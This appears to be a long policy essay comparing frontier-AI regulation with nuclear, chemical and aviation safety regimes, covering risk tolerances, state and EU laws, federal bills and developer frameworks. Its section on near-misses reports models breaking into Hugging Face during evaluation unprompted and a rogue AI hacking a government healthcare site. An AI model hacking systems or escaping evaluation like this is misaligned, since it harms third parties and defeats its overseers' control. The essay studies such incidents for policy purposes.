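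Under the 2023 proposal, a system that crossed a red line would come off the market at once. Every copy of an openly released model would have to register itself and carry code that lets a regulator shut it down. Russell said that keeping to the red lines was necessary but not sufficient for safety. The proof he requires is also much harder to provide than the proof required for reactors, since a finite set of tests can show that a model crosses a line but not that it never will. But a regulator can at least recognise when a system crosses a red line, which nobody could do with a risk limit of 1 in 100 million.

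### What the benefits are worth

Russell's number leaves out AI's potential benefits. Nuclear limits reflect benefits indirectly, because regulators set them for a technology that produces electricity, which people could value and could also get from other sources. Advanced AI might bring much larger benefits, and Jones has tried to work out how much extinction risk they could justify.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) first models an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year society uses it, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how long to run it. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. In the first year, a 1% chance of killing everyone is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so the AI is worth starting. If the yearly risk were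 2%, the equivalent loss would be about 12%, and society should never switch the AI on.

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. With a 1% risk, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on the utility function, the formula that turns consumption into wellbeing. Economists describe its shape with a number, γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value:

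- **γ = 1 (logarithmic utility).** Every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. Society runs the AI for 40 years, grows 55 times richer and accepts a 1 in 3 chance of extinction.
- **γ = 2.** Wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's numbers it stands at 6 today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. Society stops after 4.5 years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk.
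- **γ = 3.** Society stops after 2.4 years and accepts about 2%.

In the second model the whole extinction risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. He compares growth of 10% a year with a "singularity" that delivers infinite consumption immediately. He also considers an AI that halves death rates, which in the model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

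| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than greater wealth does. A person who might die in a catastrophe is then risking years of life to gain years of life, so a ceiling on the value of money doesn't matter. In the lower two rows, Amodei's 25%, read as a one-off risk of extinction, is therefore far too high if AI only makes people richer, but just about acceptable if it also doubles their lifespans.

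Every number in the table is very high by nuclear standards. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year comes to 1 in 10 million over a decade, and the most cautious entry, 1.9%, is about 190,000 times that. A defender of Russell's limit has to reject some part of Jones's model. Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". His model doesn't let society wait while researchers make AI safer, although he points out that waiting may be the best choice. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which he acknowledges many people would dispute. Giving more weight to future generations doesn't settle the matter, because it pushes the tolerable risk towards zero if AI only brings wealth but above 90% if AI also halves death rates.

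Russell would also dispute the size of the benefit. He argues that many of the promised gains don't need human-level AI, citing the protein-folding models behind a 2024 Nobel Prize. If specialised systems can deliver most of the medical progress, the reward for taking the extinction risk is only what a general system would add.

Consent matters too. Safety regulators accept much higher risks for climbers than for a factory's neighbours because climbers choose the risk. Jones's models imply that poor people should accept larger gambles than rich ones, because extra consumption does more for them, but extinction would reach everybody, so each group cannot have the risk it prefers. His figures describe what a person with certain preferences might accept on their own behalf, whereas Russell objects that companies are taking the gamble for other people. In February 2026 he said that governments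 were letting private firms "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer, a question closer to the British duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In 2020 the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a pandemic with a death rate of about 0.3%. If AI poses a 1% extinction risk over ten years and spending could halve it, Jones's baseline answer is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. Across a range of assumptions, the average is above 8%, and spending at least 1% makes sense in most cases, even if future generations are given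 no weight.

One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, roughly half of what analysts expected American companies to invest in AI in 2026. The recommended spending falls to zero in scenarios where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Nobody knows how much risk $300 billion would remove, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. The argument is still useful because someone who rejects Russell's limit and puts the risk at 1%, far below what Amodei or Musk has said, can accept it.

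### Making developers justify the difference

SaferAI, the organisation behind the framework by Campos and colleagues, asks for less than Russell does. It requires developers to justify any significant departure from other industries' risk tolerances, and they could cite AI's benefits as a justification, which Russell's limit doesn't allow. A company could submit Jones's model with γ = 3 and argue that a one-off extinction risk of 1.9% is worth taking. It would have to make that argument in writing, and critics could ask why it had chosen those assumptions.

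The framework also covers harms much smaller than extinction, for which probability estimates are easier to defend. It translates a risk tolerance into two measurements. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model is, for instance by its score on a hacking test, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Once a company has set its tolerance and the score, they determine how strong the safeguards must be.

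Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tolerates a 1% yearly chance that its model enables an attack on a power grid. Each year 200 groups would try, and a model with a certain score would give each a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Without safeguards the company should expect 0.2 successful attacks a year, so its safeguards must stop at least 95% of attempts to bring that down to 0.01. If the next model doubles each group's chance, they must stop 97.5%, and a company whose safeguards can still stop only 95% would have to hold that model back. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice the main thing they can adjust is how capable the model is.

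Almost everything in this example depends on the 200 groups and the 1 in 1,000. Campos and colleagues suggest getting such numbers by surveying experts who have seen the test results. This breaks one big guess into smaller ones that other people can check, much as fault trees did for reactors, though it still involves guesswork. Campos and colleagues also think that regulators should eventually set the tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, and that companies should consult the public until then.

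### The arms-race argument

Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, think that the standards already exist and that AI companies are using rhetoric to avoid them. American engineers developed risk analysis for nuclear technology during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, whose proposed limits Khlaaf and Myers West cite, had worked on the Manhattan Project. They argue that companies now invoke a race with China to push AI into weapons and critical infrastructure before anyone has agreed how safe it must be, and that terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" have lost their engineering meaning and become reassuring labels. They warn that this could weaken the United States, since an adversary can exploit an unreliable model that the armed forces depend on.

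Their argument doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. They call existential risks speculative and believe that talk of them has helped companies set their own standards, so they would reject Russell's calculation along with the companies' position. Their case is convincing for a model inside a weapon or a power station, which has a defined job, a failure rate that somebody can estimate, and an existing standard to meet. It is less convincing for a general model that nobody has yet installed anywhere. Nuclear regulation also developed more slowly than they suggest, since the NRC's numerical goals came decades after the first reactors.

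Russell says that the chief executives leading the AI race all want to disarm, but none can do it alone because competitors would overtake their company and investors would replace them. A rule that bound every American developer would solve this problem in the United States. It wouldn't bind Chinese developers, but Russell told Whitworth that they must submit their systems to rigorous government testing.

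If a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model, holding one back prevents little harm. This race argument works much better for misuse than for loss of control, because winning a race with a system nobody can control isn't an advantage. To use the argument against Russell, a company would have to show that its own system is safer than the rival's, which is a good part of the demonstration he is asking for.

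### Learning from near-misses

Russell says the head of a leading AI company told him that governments would regulate AI only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that such a disaster was the best outcome to hope for. The history of steamboats and chemical works gives some support to the claim that regulation follows disaster. But the nuclear industry, after ignoring an important event that hurt nobody, also learned to treat such events as warnings.

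In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes someone noticed the problem and closed a second valve. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it didn't do so in time. Eighteen months later the same sequence melted half the core of a reactor from the same company at Three Mile Island.

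The NRC has since run a programme that scores such events. Its analysts take the plant's event tree, record which safeguards failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining ones would have failed too. An event scoring at least 1 in a million counts as a precursor, and one scoring at least 1 in 1,000 as a significant precursor. When inspectors found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse, the NRC's analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Precursors give regulators evidence about rare disasters before one happens, and AI now has two plausible examples of them.

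In July, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, identifies one as GPT-5.6 Sol and describes the other as unreleased and more capable. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malice on OpenAI's part but called the incident "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). In August, OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, reports that unauthorised message boards were central to the breach.

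The second example comes from Australia, where a rogue AI hacked a government healthcare website. Bhardwaj cites it in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* as a case of an AI firm losing control of its model. He warns that without more care, such an incident will eventually do large-scale harm, for example by shutting down an electricity grid or water system or causing mass misdiagnosis.

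Russell's 2023 list of red lines included breaking into other computers, so applying his rule literally would have taken GPT-5.6 Sol off the market. The incident also exposes a weakness in his numerical test, which covers "loss of control" as well as extinction. If a model that hacks a company during a test counts as out of control, the industry already has at least one such event a year, and a limit of 1 in 100 million is irrelevant. If only an irreversible loss of control counts, a regulator needs to know how close the Hugging Face incident came to one.

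Nobody can yet say how close AI incidents have come to disaster, because AI has no counterpart to the reactor's event tree. Analysts know which safeguards stood between a stuck valve and a melted core. They have no agreed list of the barriers between a model breaking out of a test and doing lasting damage, and no agreed estimate of how often each barrier fails. The incidents also fit more than one view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect misbehaving systems to reveal themselves in small failures that people then fix, and the Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation, which is when developers look for such failures. Someone who shares Russell's fears will notice that the models acted without human oversight and reached a real company. Counting and investigating incidents would help show which view is right, and both sides could support it.

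It depends on prompt reporting, though. An American nuclear operator must notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency and send a written report on many lesser events within 60 days. Bhardwaj thinks AI companies could organise much of this themselves, as the nuclear industry did, because one firm's recklessness endangers them all. After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit every plant, grade it and report privately to its chief executive. A bad grade can raise the plant's insurance premium.

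The institute had advantages that an AI version would lack. The NRC backed it and could shut a plant down. Most utilities in the 1980s also had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by telling each other what had gone wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and a frank account of how a model escaped its test could help a competitor build a better one.

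## Laws and bills for frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires some AI companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer counts even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that the Act didn't require a report. Under a similar definition, a nuclear operator would not have had to report the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977.

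### Three state laws

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do if so. Neither the framework nor the model needs official approval. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework.

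SB 53's structure resembles the lower tier of Europe's chemical rules. But European authorities must stop a chemical site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient, and SB 53 gives California no such power over a model.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. HSE's criterion for major industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a yearly frequency, while California's Act uses the words "foreseeable and material."

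They also adopted a form of marginal risk, the test preferred by people who see AI as a normal technology. Information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if it is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Because the baseline excludes AI models, a developer can't excuse its new model by pointing out that last year's models gave the same help.

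SB 53 sets no minimum standard of safety. A company could publish a framework that accepted a 5% yearly chance of a catastrophe and follow it without breaking any limit in the Act. Each company therefore sets its own risk tolerance under Californian law, although one that chose 5% would face pressure to justify it. The Act's effect depends heavily on how closely officials read these frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the Act will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

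Two earlier bills limited risk in words rather than numbers. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, with a similar prohibition, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to be close to SB 53, and the amendments removed the prohibition. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and will require incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

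Illinois has since passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey defends mandatory transparency as the right start because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The Clinton administration gave much the same reason in 1997 for leaving internet commerce alone.

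The state laws therefore have the trigger and paperwork of hazardous-installation rules but the risk tolerance applied to general-purpose technologies. Even the paperwork may cover fewer models than legislators expected, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the 10^26 trigger.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on "general-purpose AI models" with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, based on criteria that include how many people and businesses use it. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market. The EU treats breadth, the defining feature of a general-purpose technology, as part of the hazard. That makes sense for failures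 that spread through thousands of products, but the number of business customers has little to do with whether a model could help a terrorist.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which California can't do. Companies don't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

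Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code comes closer than any American law to requiring a risk tolerance. A signatory must divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers, explain why it considers a tier acceptable, and hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable. It must define the tiers by what the model can do and may add an estimate of the risk itself, so a numerical tolerance is allowed but not required.

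METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drafted an example of a framework that would meet the code. The developer compares its test results with the tiers, judges how well its safeguards work, adds a safety margin based on its uncertainty, and proceeds only if the risk counts as acceptable. In a hypothetical example, a company requires its strongest safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more on a test of virology lab skills. Its researchers think better prompting could raise a score by ten points, so they set a ten-point margin, and a model that scores 52% also needs the strongest safeguards.

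The margin deals with errors in measuring ability. It doesn't show how likely a model that scores 60% is to contribute to an epidemic, or whether that likelihood is tolerable. The company makes that judgement, and the Commission can question it. Campos and colleagues want something similar from developers, but they would also have the company state its tolerance as a number and compare it with the tolerances used in other industries.

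### The June order and the Mythos restriction

In May 2026, *The Framework Newsletter 05.12.2026* (Settra, 2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, had confirmed the administration was considering an order for safety reviews of AI models before release, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines. President Trump's order of 2 June was milder. It created a classified process for benchmarking models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

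Ten days later the Commerce Department placed an export restriction on Claude Mythos and Fable 5, which Anthropic had derived from Mythos and already released to the public. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) recounts that the restriction covered all access to the models and lasted until 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the terms for lifting it, under which Anthropic would look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future releases, and tell the government about malicious activity.

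In the spring the White House had already asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, thought some government role was justified but objected that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no concrete threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the arrangement an improvised licensing regime. Rinehart, who is more hostile to regulation than Hashim, made nearly the same complaint about June, that companies are formally free but must meet secret standards.

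Export restrictions are a nonproliferation tool. They depend on who might obtain something, and officials can impose them without estimating the chance of harm. The government therefore treated a commercial AI model like a weapon component for 18 days, starting ten days after it had declined to treat such models like nuclear plants. The restriction was also stricter in one way than any of the chemical rules. Operators covered by the Seveso Directive can look up in advance which duties apply to a given tonnage of chlorine, but nobody has published the level of hacking ability that made Mythos too dangerous to sell on 12 June or the level that made it acceptable on 30 June.

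The review process that followed the order has been nearly as hard to inspect. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the White House gave a few technology companies an outline of the process but published no details. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the document. There can be good reason to keep a test of hacking skills secret, since publishing it would teach both developers and attackers what to look for, but that doesn't justify withholding the pass mark.

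### Bills before Congress

Congress has debated many AI bills but enacted few, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observes. The main effort in the House came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June they released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, whose most consequential provision would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). In July they followed with a narrower bill on frontier models.

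*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Its compute threshold is also 10^26 operations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on an online forum, describes two tiers of requirements. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer that also has $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years must, in addition, register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.

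Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed private verifier to assess them continuously. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) puts the penalty for breaches at up to $1 million per violation per day. This part of the bill licenses the verifier, not the model. The nearest historical parallel is the insurer who approved a mill's wiring, but the verifier, unlike the insurer, would not have to pay for the damage if a disaster followed.

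Verifiers would judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This wording sets a standard for the safeguards, not for the risk that remains after them. A developer that had adopted every known safeguard might pass even if its model were still very dangerous, because nobody could reasonably ask it to do more. Such a developer would meet the British duty to do what is reasonably practicable, but could still fall in the unacceptable band of Britain's three.

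Senators from both parties worked on a different bill in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce it within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would put a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). This comes closest to the British approach, in which the operator has a general duty and must be ready to justify its conduct to an inspector.

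A duty to take reasonable steps contains no numbers, but anyone who applies it needs them. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster is worth its price if that chance is 2%. If the chance is 0.2%, a company could refuse to pay under an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a British inspector who applied a disproportion factor of ten would still require the safeguard. The senators would therefore leave both the probability and the factor to the commerce secretary and the courts.

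Some proposals leave no room for such judgements. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill in September to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. A permanent ban sets the risk tolerance at zero. This avoids the problem of verifying a limit of 1 in 100 million, but someone still has to decide which systems count as superintelligent, and developers will dispute that decision as strongly as they would a probability.

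Advocacy groups have concentrated on who sets the standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed in August that the federal government set binding standards for each developer's framework and that government examiners check them. Private verifiers would help only once their market was strong enough to resist capture by the companies that pay them. In September the group and many other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked the Senate to give the government the power to set mandatory standards. They called the risks from the most advanced systems "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential", but they didn't propose a maximum level for those risks.

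### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, identified the blueprint's most important requirements as evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that allow comparison between companies, third-party audits, and a procurement gate, which would make passing a condition of selling to the government. The institute objects that all four depend on things that don't exist yet, including evaluation methods, certified assessors, and ways to measure loss of control and recursive self-improvement, and that the blueprint gives single sentences to work that will take years.

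Under a procurement gate, the government would buy only from companies that meet its requirements, much as the mill insurers refused to cover buildings with unapproved fittings. This can work well without any legal limit on risk, as the wiring code did, but it affects only companies that want government contracts.

Anthropic's position is harder to classify. In 2025 it proposed requiring large developers to write, before deployment, a framework for assessing and mitigating "unreasonable" catastrophic risks. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that advanced models might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than cars or aircraft, according to Parameter's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Threatens Global Security Like Nuclear Arms*. Yet he chose the Federal Aviation Administration as his regulatory model. He wanted independent evaluators to test the most advanced systems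 before release for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, autonomous failures and automated research. In Parameter's account, he adopted aviation's practice of testing before release but did not mention its numerical limit on catastrophic failures.

The bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was weaker than that comparison suggests. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The burden of proof would fall on the government, whereas in aviation the manufacturer must satisfy the regulator before an airline can fly a new aircraft. The bill would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part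 because the wording was not precise enough.

The requirement that danger be imminent is hard to meet for this kind of harm. An inspector can show a judge a cracked pipe, but if a model would help one user in a million start an epidemic, there would be no sign that this user was about to appear. By the time anyone could show that he was, blocking the model might do little good. People who worry about government overreach will reasonably see the requirement as protection against another secret decision like the one in June. A published standard that a court could review would address that worry without requiring the danger to be imminent.

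### Plans modelled on nuclear regulation

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wants a federal AI agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An agency that copied the commission closely would require developers to get permission before operating, but it would not set a binding limit on the chance of a disaster.

Two features of nuclear regulation would suit AI badly. Even after the reforms of 2025, the NRC's target for deciding on a new reactor is 18 months, in which time an AI company may replace its best model several times. The NRC also applies a cost test before requiring new safeguards at existing plants, which protects owners who have spent billions building them. An AI regulator, however, would often discover after approval that a model could do more than anyone had thought, and would want to tighten its conditions quickly.

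Other plans borrow from the institutions around nuclear energy. FedScoop reported that a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying a system. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, proposes an independent agency that would license any training run above 10^25 operations, so regulation would begin before a model existed.

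The most detailed borrowing is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026. The document names no author, but it comes from Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, who announced it under that title in a news release of 17 November, reproduced by Targeted News Service. Kelly wants to treat AI as America treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems, on the principle that "the more dangerous it is, the tighter the controls".

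Under Kelly's plan, the national standards agency, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would first write a scale of hazard levels, with the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to the models and buildings. Finally, AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to pass independent tests before use, and companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability.

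Kelly took the hazard scale from two existing systems. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into three categories by how far the harm from an accident could reach: beyond the site, across the site, or only around the work area. For many buildings the category depends on the amount of each radioactive material inside. Under the department's 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 were enough for the lowest category and 900 grams for the middle one. Analysts assign the category as if the safeguards had failed, because it is used to decide how many safeguards the building needs. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has four biosafety levels for laboratories, which depend on how easily a microbe spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. Researchers who handle Ebola work at the fourth level, using sealed cabinets or wearing pressurised suits.

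Neither system sets a limit on the yearly probability of a disaster. Each bases its precautions on the severity of the hazard, which suits AI better than a limit such as Russell's because testers can measure what a model can do more easily than they can predict how often someone will misuse it. But the danger from a pathogen such as Ebola is usually more stable than the danger from a model. A model's hazard level can change when users give it new tools or find a better way to prompt it, so examiners would have to keep reclassifying models after release.

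The examiners also have two precedents. Bank supervisors keep teams inside the largest American banks, and the NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Kelly's examiners would address a weakness in the state laws, under which officials mainly see what companies send them. But Kelly's document proposes no licence and does not say whether an examiner could stop a release. Nuclear inspectors have influence largely because the NRC can shut down a plant. Without a similar power behind them, Kelly's examiners might be able to do little about what they learned until a company lied.

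### The developers' own frameworks

California requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks, so the wording matters more than it did when the frameworks were voluntary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. They all set capability thresholds and call for stronger security and stronger limits on use when a model crosses one. Anthropic loosely based its safety levels on the CDC's biosafety levels in 2023, so Kelly's plan would in part have the government adopt a company's analogy.

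Where companies state a risk tolerance, they do so in words rather than numbers. In version 2.2 of its policy, from 2025, Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, quotes OpenAI's aim that "residual risk remains at acceptable levels". An outsider can't learn from either phrase what the company would refuse to accept. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest level, but still sells access to it, having judged its safeguards sufficient. Like a Seveso tier, a capability level determines which precautions a company takes but doesn't by itself prohibit anything.

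OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's definition starts at more than 50 people, so a model that could help someone kill 500 would concern the state even if it fell short of OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's risk tolerance also depends partly on its competitors. Version 2 of its framework, from 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

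One company, Elon Musk's xAI, did publish numbers. Its August 2025 framework made it a condition of deployment that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with weapons. This threshold is precise and easy to test, but it limits how often the safeguard fails, not how much harm follows. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, a user who tries 14 wordings of the same question has about an even chance of getting an answer. To turn the figure into a risk tolerance, xAI would also need to estimate how many people will try, how often, and what they could do with the answer.

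*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%. The benchmark comes from the framework by Campos and colleagues, which assumes that AI belongs in the same class as those industries, so someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software would not accept the test. The low scores are still informative about companies whose own leaders compare their products with nuclear materials.

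### Numbers and procedures

The table includes the plans that would change most. The row for Khanna's agency describes what it would do if it copied the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

| Instrument | Borrows from | Trigger | Who must show what | When | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Internet-era light regulation, with reporting like that for chemical sites | 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million for most duties (California and New York) | Developer publishes its safety framework and reports incidents | At release and after | None |
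| EU AI Act and code of practice | Both comparisons | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Developer shows the Commission that it has assessed and reduced the risks | Before release and after | "Acceptable", as the developer defines it; a number is optional |
| White House order, June 2026 | Voluntary government testing | None that is mandatory | Developer submits to classified benchmarks | Before wide release | None published |
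| Mythos restriction, June 2026 | Arms export controls | Official decision on named models | Anthropic satisfies the Commerce Department | After release | None published |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports | 10^26 operations, then revenue and spending | Largest developers satisfy a licensed verifier | Continuously | "Acceptable levels" of mitigation |
| Senate draft | General duty of care | Request from the commerce secretary | Developer proves that it takes reasonable steps | Before or after | "Reasonable steps" |
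| Sanders bill | Prohibition | Superintelligence | Nobody, since no proof would suffice | Before development | Zero |
| Khanna's agency | Nuclear licensing | Operating a covered system | Developer shows adequate protection | Before operation | Words in law, numbers as policy |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Audits and government purchasing | Sale to the government, for the procurement gate | Developer passes evaluations and audits | Before purchase | None |
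| Anthropic's leaked bill | Court orders | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government persuades a court | Before or after | "Imminent" catastrophe |
| Kelly's framework | Nuclear sites, biosafety laboratories, banks | Hazard level | Developer shows examiners that its safeguards match the level | During development and after | None |
| Developers' own frameworks | Biosafety levels | Dangerous capability | Developer satisfies itself | Mostly before release | "Acceptable" |

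Lawmakers have borrowed procedures from the regulation of hazardous installations, but none has set a limit on the probability of an accident. The numbers in their laws and bills are compute thresholds that trigger obligations (10^25 or 10^26 operations), sizes of harm (50 people, $1 billion) and fines. A legislator who wanted to copy HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 people would first have to decide what counts as a site in AI. If the limit applied to each developer, ten developers who each just met it would together produce such an accident about once in 500 years. If it applied to each model, the total risk would grow with every release.

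AI laws that rely on procedures rather than probabilities follow the history of nuclear power more closely than critics on either side tend to assume. But early nuclear regulators turned "adequate protection" into tests that a plant could pass or fail, such as the temperature limit for emergency cooling, and AI laws lack these. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act or an examiner under Kelly's plan would have to decide whether safeguards are good enough without such a test, so two of them could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

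Kelly gives the agencies six months to write the missing standards. The nuclear rule on emergency cooling came 17 years after the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened, and it covered one kind of accident in one family of reactors. AI agencies would have a head start, since developers have already described dangerous abilities and Britain's AI Security Institute has built networks for testing one of them, hacking. Six months might be enough to publish a scale for that ability. But nobody has yet agreed on how to measure loss of control, so the Institute for Security and Technology's complaint about OpenAI's blueprint also applies to Kelly's plan.

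## When the choice of comparison changes the verdict

Officials who write the missing standards for AI will probably look to older industries, whose histories are more alike than people who cite them tend to suggest. In electricity, steam, software, nuclear power and chemicals, governments or insurers applied their strictest rules to the part that could cause a large accident. Limits on the probability of that accident came decades later or not at all.

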